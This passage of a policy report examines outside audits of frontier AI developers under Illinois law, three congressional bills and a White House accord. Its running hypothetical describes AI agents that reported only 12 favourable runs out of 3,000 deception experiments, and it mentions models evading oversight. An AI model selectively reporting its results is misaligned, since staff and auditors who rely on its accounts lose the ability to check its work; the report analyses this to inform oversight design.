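The company must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The word "materials" is broad enough to include raw data, code and experiment logs, if the auditor needs them. The clause doesn't mention testing the model or interviewing staff, although an audit would be hard to complete without answers from the company's staff.

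The company can control how the auditor works to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It may restrict note-taking, forbid the auditor to copy or remove documents, and require the auditor to read them on the company's premises. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, advises companies to write these rules into the auditor's contract well in advance.

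An auditor can read a policy or meeting minutes fairly easily under these conditions. Reanalysing thousands of experiments would be much harder without a copy of the data, and the auditor would probably have to do it on the company's own computers. The Act does not explicitly limit how strict the restrictions can be, but restrictions that made the audit impossible would conflict with the auditor's right of access.

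The auditor then writes a signed report, which must contain:

- whether the company has "substantially complied" with section 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry out their duties;
- the names of the people involved, any conflicts of interest they have and how the auditor manages such conflicts;
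- the audit's methods and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed.

The last item should help readers judge how thorough the audit was, because an auditor who saw only policies and sign-off sheets has to disclose that. The second item is weaker than it was in the first version of the audit clause. That version, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), required the auditor to report every instance of noncompliance it identified, however small.

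### Checking compliance or checking the research

Lawyers describe the audit's scope differently. Levi and colleagues and Latham & Watkins write that it covers compliance with the Act, while Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* limits it to the framework requirements. The enacted text refers to "the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10, which covers the framework, the transparency reports on new models, the confidential summaries about internal use and the ban on false statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections.

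Three of the topics that a framework must address bear directly on safety research. The company must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards, and how it reviews its risk assessments and the adequacy of its safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. It must also describe how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must do what it describes, so an internal study of an unreleased model can come up in the audit. It's less clear whether the auditor may judge the study or only confirm that it exists.

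The narrower view has good support in the text. The clause calls for an "audit of compliance", and the framework only has to describe the company's approach. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) concludes that the auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework, and doesn't evaluate the model or the adequacy of its safeguards. The law firm Akerman similarly writes that the Act doesn't empower Illinois to decide which models are good or bad. Mary Edly-Allen, the bill's sponsor in the state Senate, said the audits are meant to ensure compliance (Schweikert, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, 2026). On this view, if a developer promises in its framework that a study of deception will precede internal use, the auditor checks that someone did the study and that the right people read it in time.

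A practical argument also supports the narrow view. Experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model is safe, so an auditor who failed a company because its study was unconvincing would be enforcing a scientific standard that the legislature never set.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes AI audits as more demanding than ordinary compliance work because companies have to substantiate their judgments about model safety and show that their safeguards work. The competence rule fits this description, since an auditor wouldn't need experts in frontier models just to check dates and signatures. An auditor would also struggle to tell whether a company seriously reviewed the "adequacy" of its safeguards without looking at the evidence the company had.

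Section 17 of the Act, on equivalent federal rules, suggests that the legislators thought Illinois auditors would examine risk assessments. Under that section, a federal law qualifies only if it requires audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks" that are at least substantially equivalent to the Illinois ones. But the same sentence of the Act refers to audits of incident reporting, which section 10(d) doesn't cover, so the drafting may just be loose.

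The best argument for letting the auditor test a study comes from section 10(f), which contains the same ban on false statements about catastrophic risk as California's law. The auditor has to check compliance with all of section 10, including this ban. Suppose the company with the chemical-weapons filter from the first section claims publicly that its filter withstands determined attackers. An auditor can't tell whether the claim is misleading without examining the study behind it, and would then learn that engineers had tuned the filter on the test questions.

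The ban has the same good-faith exception as California's. The auditor would still need to see the study, because whether a belief was reasonable depends on what the staff knew.

The narrow view is probably right as a starting point. An auditor can't fail a company merely because someone could have designed a better study, but can examine a study's soundness if the framework promises sound studies or if the company has made claims that depend on the study being sound. Much of the audit therefore depends on the company's own wording. An auditor can check a promise to test with at least 500 dangerous questions by counting them, but has to judge the method if the framework promises a test that reflects what a determined attacker would try.

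As in California, companies have a legal reason to keep their promises vague, and the audit requirement strengthens that reason. Cooley warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that several frameworks already contain lines such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which nobody can meaningfully audit.

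The assessment of internal controls may be a more practical way to bring the research into the audit. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't define "internal controls". Latham & Watkins suggest that the term could include a chief AI safety officer, board oversight and procedures for escalating incidents. An auditor could reasonably add how the company checks research, especially research by AI agents, before relying on it. The auditor could then criticise a weak checking process without first proving that any particular study was wrong.

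### What the state receives

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. The company makes the redactions itself, under the same rules as for its other published documents. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

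DLA Piper observes that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. The first version of the clause would have let the Attorney General and the agency obtain the report on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. The Illinois General Assembly replaced it with the version that became law, which lets them request the report subject to the company's usual redactions. They already receive that redacted version automatically, so the right to request it seems to add almost nothing.

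Yet the Act also exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the state, and any of the auditor's working papers that reach officials, from public-records requests. The same substitute version introduced this exemption. Legislators evidently expected the state to obtain some full reports, despite removing the main way to get them. A company could hand one over voluntarily, or the Attorney General might get one through a lawsuit.

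The state could also use the exemption to argue that its right to request the report entitles it to a copy with fewer redactions than the published one. A company may redact only what is necessary, and it's less necessary to hide a trade secret from officials who can keep the document confidential than from the public. The company would reply that the Act requires it to send the state "the redacted report" and doesn't mention a second version. A court could accept either argument, but the company's reading is more natural.

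Officials could also challenge individual redactions. The Attorney General can seek a fine if a company fails to publish or send a compliant document, and a report with unnecessary redactions arguably isn't compliant. But officials would have to suspect that a redaction was unjustified without knowing what it concealed.

The Act makes large frontier developers share the cost of administering it, so money is less of an obstacle for the agency. The agency could use these fees to hire people who understand the reports, but they would still be reading an edited account by an auditor the company chose.

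### Fines

Fines depend on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue. A company can be fined if it fails to have the audit done, breaks its own framework, makes a prohibited false statement, or fails to report an incident or to publish or send a required document. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $3 million is about 0.6% of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it's a far smaller share.

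The list doesn't include obstructing the auditor. The Attorney General could argue that an audit without the required access doesn't satisfy section 10(d), and seek a fine on that basis. The Act sets no fine for a careless auditor, whereas a clause that California's legislature dropped in 2025 would have set one. A company with a bad report can keep using and selling its models, though the report may help the Attorney General show that the company broke its framework.

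### Support from developers and the shortage of auditors

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Ann O'Leary as saying that state laws like this one were helping to create "a de facto nationwide approach" in the absence of federal action. A lobbyist for Anthropic told a Senate committee that the company supported the bill. Both statements date from mid-May, when the bill was stronger than the final law and still gave the state access to nearly complete audit reports.

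The rest of the industry was harder to persuade about the audit. In committee on 13 May, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. His objection was reasonable, because the first version required only that auditors follow "best practices". Lawmakers then added the rules on competence, financial interests and confidentiality, and delayed the start from 2027 to 2028. Schweikert reports that the amendments drew on requests from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and the non-profit Secure AI. The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5.

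Trade groups still wanted the governor to veto it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association argued in CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) that nobody had established certification standards, licences or oversight for AI auditors. Audits could therefore become "process for process's sake". It wanted Illinois to copy Virginia and first study whether such a system was feasible. NetChoice (2026), another trade group, wrote that companies would have to hire non-existent auditors to apply non-existent standards or risk fines of up to $3 million. (The $3 million maximum applies only to repeat violations.)

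The Act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", which in American accounting normally means the rules for auditing financial statements. Those rules don't explain how to check whether an AI developer assessed catastrophic risk properly, and the Act doesn't direct any agency to write standards for the new audits.

In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, James and Chase Malackowski (2026) support the law but see the same gap. They run an AI assurance company, so they would gain from a market for audits. They explain that the large accounting firms know how to audit an organisation against a written framework and can hire technical experts, but will find it harder to fit the experts' work into a recognised audit method. Specialist evaluation labs have the expertise, but they test models rather than audit organisations, and many have research relationships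 with the developers. The Act prohibits only financial interests, so the column overstates the law when it says such relationships are forbidden.

Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, replied that small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could already do the work, Capitol News Illinois reported. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues, much as California's Assembly committee did, that a legal duty with a delayed start will help create the missing auditors and methods. It also calls the audit fairly modest, because auditors would compare a company's conduct with the company's own framework.

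Accounting firms can probably perform a narrow compliance audit by 2028. Far fewer people can judge whether a study of deception supports its conclusion, and they have no settled method to follow. The shortage of auditors is therefore a weak objection to the narrow audit most lawyers expect, but a much stronger one to an audit that reviews research. The shortage also makes the narrow audit more likely in practice, since auditors will tend to offer what they know how to do.

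The Malackowskis compare the situation to 1894, when an insurance investigator opened a laboratory in Chicago to test electrical products, and the laboratory later became Underwriters Laboratories. That history is an encouraging sign that testing institutions can be built, but it is less encouraging about measurement. Although a tester can see whether a wire has caught fire, experts don't yet agree on how to tell whether a model is hiding something.

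Other states may supply some of the missing standards. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects Virginia's legislature to consider a licensing system for auditors in early 2027, and California is drawing up its own criteria. Auditors in Illinois could treat either state's standards as "best practices" without a change in the law. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that the Illinois agency publish non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. This seems worth doing before the first contracts are signed, because otherwise each company and its auditor will decide for themselves what is adequate.

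Illinois has no exemption for a company that can't find a qualified auditor, unlike the EU Code of Practice, which exempts signatories that can't find an evaluator. The company would have to rely on the Attorney General's judgment about whether to sue, and on the rule that fines depend on severity. Illinois's stricter rule at least gives companies a reason to help create a market for auditors.

### Accepting a federal audit instead

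Section 17 lets developers comply with Illinois law by following an equivalent federal regime. The agency, in consultation with the Attorney General, must list the federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that qualify. A qualifying regime's incident-reporting rules must be at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, and it must address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way. It must also require independent audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter.

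In the first version of the bill, the federal route covered only incident reporting and had no audit condition. Lawmakers added the condition when they extended the route to the whole Act. Without it, a developer could have avoided the Illinois audit by following a federal regime that didn't require one. Morrison Foerster notes that the similar clauses in California and New York lack this condition.

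A company that wants to use the federal route declares this to the agency. Illinois then treats the company as complying with the Illinois Act to the extent that it meets the federal requirements, and any failure to meet them also violates the Act. The company can later withdraw its declaration.

No federal law requires such audits. Latham & Watkins thinks a future federal framework could qualify if it included audits, incident reporting and risk assessment. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary review of new models, so it doesn't meet the condition. One bill before Congress would assign this work to licensed auditors. If a federal audit replaced the Illinois one, Illinois might stop receiving the reports, unless the agency required an equivalent regime to include equivalent publication.

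### The test case

The Illinois audit requirement applies more directly than the other laws considered so far to the company whose AI agents reported 12 of their 3,000 experiments. A large developer's framework has to cover all its frontier models, including those it uses only internally. The Act doesn't specify how much a company must do in Illinois to be covered, but this company almost certainly would be if it sold other models there.

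Suppose the audit takes place in 2028. The auditor asks how the company decided to use the model extensively and receives the risk assessment, which cites the agents' study. The company also hands over the agents' report and the 20 transcripts that staff read. None of these documents includes the number of experiments the agents ran, so the auditor has to think to ask for it.

If the auditor does ask, and then requests the 2,988 missing records, the company can object that they aren't "reasonably necessary" for a compliance audit. Its case is strong if the framework promises only that senior staff will review evidence about deception before extensive internal use, because they did review it and the auditor can confirm this without the records.

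The objection fails if the framework requires staff to verify AI-produced research before relying on it. Reading one report and 20 transcripts may not amount to verification, and the auditor needs the full records to find out what the staff missed. If the records show that deception usually didn't fall, the auditor could report a material deviation from the framework.

The ban on false statements gives the auditor another argument, whatever the company promises in its framework. If the company's confidential summary for the state repeats the agents' result, the auditor has to consider whether the summary is misleading, and 12 chosen runs aren't enough to determine that. The company could still rely on the good-faith exception, as in California.

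Even with access, the auditor may have to analyse 3,000 runs on site without taking copies. The company may also have deleted some of the logs, since Illinois, like California, doesn't specifically require it to keep them. If the company refuses to share the logs or no longer has them, the auditor could say so in the report's description of the information reviewed.

The company could then redact parts of that explanation that would reveal trade secrets about its training method. The number of unreported runs, 2,988, isn't obviously a trade secret, so the company would struggle to justify redacting it. If the number stayed in, the state and the public would learn about the missing runs, possibly a year or more after the company started using the model.

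## Three bills before the US Congress

Illinois will accept a federal audit in place of the one it requires, but no federal law requires an audit yet. Three proposals in Congress would change that: Rep. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ mainly in who does the evaluations and how much a company may do without permission.

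| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Releasing a model | Allowed unless the government blocks it | Needs approval first | Model must meet government safety standards |
| Internal use | Covered in the July version | Approval applies to release | Evaluators test the model beforehand |
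| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Republican sponsors | None | None | One |

None of the three is close to becoming law. Schiff introduced MONITOR on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The sponsors of SAFE published an outline on 19 November and a full draft about two weeks later. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next one. Democrats will then have the majority, which should help, since Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the bills. But bills can stall even after clearing committee. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

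### How licensed auditors would work

California's SB 813 makes licensed private auditors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), available but does not require their use. Virginia's legislature considered a licensing system but settled for a study of the idea in SB 384, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The Great American AI Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released as a discussion draft in June 2026, would have required large frontier developers nationwide to hire an IVO within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The IVO would have checked whether the company had complied with the Act and judged whether its measures against catastrophic risk were adequate.

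An IVO could report that a company's framework was too weak even if the company had kept every promise in it. The Illinois audit, at least on the narrow reading, does not assess whether the framework is adequate.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced on 23 July, contains the draft's rules on frontier models in a revised form. It splits the two jobs according to a company's size over the preceding three years:

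- A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development would need a compliance audit every year. The auditor would have to be competent but wouldn't need a licence. The clause follows the Illinois one closely, though it also gives the auditor access to staff and computer systems.
- A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also need an IVO to assess whether its risk management is adequate.

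The bill calls these companies large and very large frontier developers, so its "large" doesn't match the $500 million line in the state laws.

For the biggest companies, the July text sets out this procedure:

1. An auditor applies for a licence to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post. It explains its methods, describes its experts' qualifications and shows that it is independent of the AI industry.
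2. The developer hires a licensed IVO and gives it "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and any other information reasonably necessary for the work.
3. At least every six months, the IVO reports on whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. It identifies weaknesses and recommends corrections. The report goes to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time.
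4. The company has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about the recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to say whether that is enough, and the company must pass this opinion on to the Under Secretary.
5. If the IVO decides that new information has undermined one of its earlier findings, it sends a supplemental report within seven days.
6. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident or to reproduce an IVO's findings.

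The procedure covers risks from internal use as well as from release. An IVO would have enough access to review research, since it could read an experiment's logs, question the people who ran it and redo the analysis. The company may impose security restrictions, but they must be narrowly tailored, and the IVO must describe any material limit on its work. The methods in an IVO's licence application and the Under Secretary's minimum requirements for assessments would determine whether it reviews research. If those were lax, an IVO could spend its six months reading policies without reviewing any research.

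Federal officials would also see much more than Illinois officials will. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could demand the unredacted report and its supporting material, which the company and the IVO would have to keep for at least five years. The public would get a redacted copy. An official who thought a redaction was excessive could ask the Under Secretary to check it against the original.

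The weakest part of the July text is its definition of adequate safeguards as those that ensure a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO applying this strictly would have to weigh, say, faster drug research against a small chance of a pandemic, and a very useful model could justify more danger than a mediocre one. Auditors have no method for making such comparisons, so they would probably concentrate on the probability of harm, which would at least lead them to the company's safety studies.

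It's also unclear whether a company must act on an IVO's recommendations. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, noticed that under the June draft a company could hire an auditor, hand over its records and then do nothing meaningful about the results. The July text requires a written response, and a company that refused to respond or withheld access could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. But no clause plainly obliges the company to adopt a recommendation. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", though the phrase is in a list of rules for IVOs, so a court might decide that it applies only to IVOs.

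If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Most flaws in safety research are far less serious. If a company refused to stop relying on an unsound study, the government could order another assessment or count on bad publicity, but might not be able to do much else.

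Trahan's revised bill keeps the IVOs and the power to block dangerous models, but drops the July version's override of stronger state laws. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so a lot would still depend on each IVO's judgment. Obernolte hasn't joined the revised bill, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

### Approval before release in the MONITOR Act

Schiff's bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current control over releases.

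Under FRONTIER, a company can release its model unless the government finds a reason to stop it, so gaps in the research favour the company. Under MONITOR, the company must wait for a licence, so gaps can delay the release. Officials who doubted a safety study could withhold approval until they had seen the data, which would give the company a strong incentive to supply it. The reviewer's formal rights of access would therefore matter less than under FRONTIER.

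IVOs would conduct the reviews, and their findings would presumably go to the regulator, which needs them to make its decision. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and called for a law to require them (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

The value of an approval depends on the agency's ability to review models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a different proposal, under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. An overstretched agency would have to delay models or approve them without adequate review.

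The bigger gap is internal use. MONITOR requires approval to release a model, so a company that used its best model only for its own research apparently wouldn't have to apply.

### Evaluators inside the company and human oversight in the SAFE AI Act

SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

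Maloy describes the evaluators as "an outside set of eyes to check their work" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). External evaluation means testing a model, which doesn't automatically include checking the company's own studies. But evaluators who work inside the company may hear which results its researchers don't trust, and they can tell the government without waiting for the company to redact a report. The final text would need to specify whether evaluators can demand experiment logs, and the sponsors are still taking comments.

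Another SAFE provision comes closer to covering AI-produced research than anything in the other two bills. CAISI could require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" of AI development. It could also require them to specify and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research and development.

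Much would depend on the level of oversight that CAISI specified. A manager who approves an agent's summary is overseeing the agent in some sense, but may not know whether the summary is right. CAISI could require more, such as having staff decide which experiments go into a safety report or redo a random sample of the agents' analyses. People can't check everything when a company runs tens of thousands of agents, so a useful rule would have to specify what they check and how.

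The company's own employees would do this oversight. The rule would give the government's evaluators something definite to check, but it wouldn't by itself entitle an outsider to examine the research.

A narrower proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how AI systems research and develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. CAISI could do this without checking any company's safety studies.

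### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. It too relies on outside evaluators, who would periodically assess companies and their models. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

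These evaluators would face much weaker supervision than under FRONTIER. They could certify themselves, as *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Bullock predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

Blocking a model would also be harder under Anthropic's draft than under the July FRONTIER Act. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, using the same casualty and damage thresholds as the state laws. The Secretary of Commerce could then issue an order under the FRONTIER Act that takes effect as soon as the company receives it, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the department to petition a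 federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

The court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

Anthropic said the draft contained "sensible policies" that it had advocated since June. A reasonable argument for involving a judge is that an official who can halt a product alone can misuse that power. In June, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models by using export controls that weren't designed for AI. But the risk of misuse isn't a reason to let evaluators certify themselves, or to bar the department from ever writing standards.

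Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft improves on FRONTIER in some respects, including its provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research, but is much weaker overall. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise part of the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, conceded that the draft's language on overriding state laws was "not precise enough".

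### Captured auditors

An IVO that assessed only the biggest developers would have few possible clients. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs, and losing one of five customers would hurt any business. Bullock expects auditors in Illinois to compete over who causes their clients the least trouble.

His remedy is federal rulemaking, and the July FRONTIER Act provides for much of it. The Under Secretary would write rules on conflicts of interest. An IVO would lose its licence if its independence was compromised, or if a model it had verified proved to have inadequate safeguards and it hadn't given proper warning. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report on the independence of IVOs every year, and Illinois has nothing comparable.

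But the July text also protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. An injured person, or the family of someone who died, would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms would agree to assess a frontier model, because a single disaster could bankrupt them. In an endorsement of the bill that Capitol Releases reproduces, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes IVOs, called for a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". The immunity makes his case harder to accept, because a careless IVO would mostly be risking its licence.

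SAFE avoids this problem by using government staff, who don't need developers' fees. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that government assessments could be faster and more independent while there are so few frontier labs. They would also be more exposed to political influence. The Commerce Department would run the evaluations, and Bullock notes that its Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of concerns about AI safety. An IVO would be somewhat more independent of a hostile or indifferent administration, though it would still need a licence from the same department.

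Government evaluation seems the better choice for now, if the agency can hire enough experts. IVOs would make more sense if there were more frontier developers.

### Cost

Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Companies that compete on speed will resent the staff time that compulsory audits take even more than the expense. Rep. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor of the July bill, replied that it covers only a handful of companies and spares smaller ones unnecessary red tape.

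The direct cost looks small for the companies that would need an IVO. If the assessments cost $20 million a year, three years would cost $60 million, or 0.6% of the $10 billion that a company must have spent on AI development to fall under the rule. The computing power to reproduce large experiments could cost much more, but an IVO could start with the existing logs and rerun only the most important results.

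### Federal override of state laws

The June draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, a restriction known as preemption. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet but thought the preemption made it harmful on balance. He would have accepted federal audit and transparency rules replacing the equivalent state ones, but courts would probably have read the clause as blocking more state laws than those.

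Supporters of preemption want companies to follow one set of rules. The July bill was meant to create a uniform national standard and prevent a patchwork of state regulations, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and binding government safety standards. SAFE comes closest to meeting all these demands.

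All three current bills leave stronger state laws in place. Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling". Companies could therefore face a federal review and an Illinois audit in the same year, but the Illinois law allows the state to accept a federal regime as equivalent. Illinois could probably do so for FRONTIER, whose compliance audit closely resembles its own, if the final bill keeps the July wording.

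Preemption could return in the negotiations. Obernolte has long supported it, and the next Congress will need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to enact any of these bills.

### Delay

SAFE would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start after 18 months. Claude's role in Anthropic's research grew so quickly during 2026 that companies may be doing research very differently by the time those measures take effect.

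FRONTIER might not be faster, even though its deadlines are shorter. Under the July text, the Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules. Very large developers must then hire an IVO within a year of the first licence being granted to one with room for clients. If licensing took three months, a company could wait about 21 months before hiring its first IVO. If no suitable IVO applied for a licence, the duty to hire one would never begin.

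Some delay is hard to avoid, because a regulator has to hire people and write rules that survive a challenge in court. But a bill could require companies to start keeping complete experiment records on the day it becomes law, since they can do that before a regulator or an auditor is ready. Reviewers who arrived 18 months later could then examine the records from that period.

### The test case

If the revised FRONTIER Act keeps the July terms, and the company whose AI agents reported 12 of their 3,000 experiments is big enough to need an IVO, the IVO would have to judge whether the company's safeguards for internal use are adequate. The company relies on the agents' study to show that its model rarely deceives anyone, so the IVO could hardly judge the safeguards without judging the study. In Illinois, the company could argue that a compliance auditor doesn't need the records of the 2,988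 unreported experiments. That argument would be much weaker under the FRONTIER Act, and withholding the records could cost the company up to $1 million a day.

The IVO would still have to find out that the runs exist. It could ask the staff, but they may have read only the agents' report and the 20 transcripts. An IVO with access to the company's systems could look for the logs itself.

If the logs showed that deception usually didn't fall, the IVO could recommend that the company stop relying on the study and monitor the model more closely. The company could reply that it disagreed. The Under Secretary would learn of the dispute and could order another assessment, but unless the risk was imminent, the company could probably keep using the model. A smaller company that needed only the compliance audit would probably pass it, as it would under the narrow reading of the Illinois law.

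Under MONITOR, the company apparently wouldn't need approval, because it isn't releasing the model. If it later applied to sell the model, the regulator could refuse until an IVO had examined every run, but by then the company might have been using the model for a year.

Under SAFE, government evaluators would test the model before the company used it internally, but that alone wouldn't show whether the training method worked. CAISI could help more by using its power over human oversight to require that a person check how agents choose the results they report. Reading 20 transcripts wouldn't meet that requirement, and an evaluator inside the company could ask who had done the check. But if Congress passed the bill in June 2027, the requirement probably couldn't take effect before December 2028.

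## The White House accord and other voluntary reviews

The bills in Congress may take years to pass. Meanwhile, six AI companies have promised the White House that each will hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, a year before Illinois starts to require one. The promise isn't legally binding, and the companies can decide what the auditor does. The most thorough outside reviews of safety research so far have also been voluntary, and METR did most of them at Anthropic.

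### The accord and its deadlines

President Trump and six technology executives signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on 29 September 2026, after the Hugging Face hack raised public concern about AI safety. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the executives: Sundar Pichai (Alphabet, which owns Google), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia) and Elon Musk (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI). Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed the EU Code, are not on the list.

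Each company made four commitments:

1. It will have internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. It will give an internal team the power to make sure these controls work.
3. It will have an outsider assess them.
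4. An independent committee of its board will review internal reports on them.

The accord contained no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed some deadlines with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. Each should have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies set only a target for board review of compliance. They "will aim to" have their board committees meet for this by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

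Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. Zuckerberg described it as a start. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) says in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the accord is in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

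### What the auditor will do

According to the White House, the auditor's job is "to monitor model safety". That could mean anything from reading the company's policies to reanalysing its experiments. It most likely means checking the company's internal controls. These controls apply during training, so the audit could cover models that the company never releases. Most of the EU Code's rules on outside evaluation don't cover such models. But an auditor can confirm that a control exists and runs every day without assessing the quality of the research behind it.

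The published terms don't specify what the auditor may see, what qualifications it needs, how independent it must be or who receives its report. Stan points out that there is also no deadline for finishing the audit. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract with an accounting firm on 31 December and settling the scope later. The 3 December announcement named no auditors. METR is an obvious candidate at Anthropic, where it already works, but that arrangement began before the companies agreed to the December deadline.

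The board committees may meet only a month after the auditors are hired. They will probably have to rely on what the internal teams tell them.

President Biden obtained similar promises from seven companies in July 2023. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), these included external red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave. The companies intended the promises to last until regulations covered much the same issues, according to the same document. O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press noted at the time that the promises didn't specify who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account. Three years later, the companies have agreed on a date for hiring an auditor.

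### Pressure from the government

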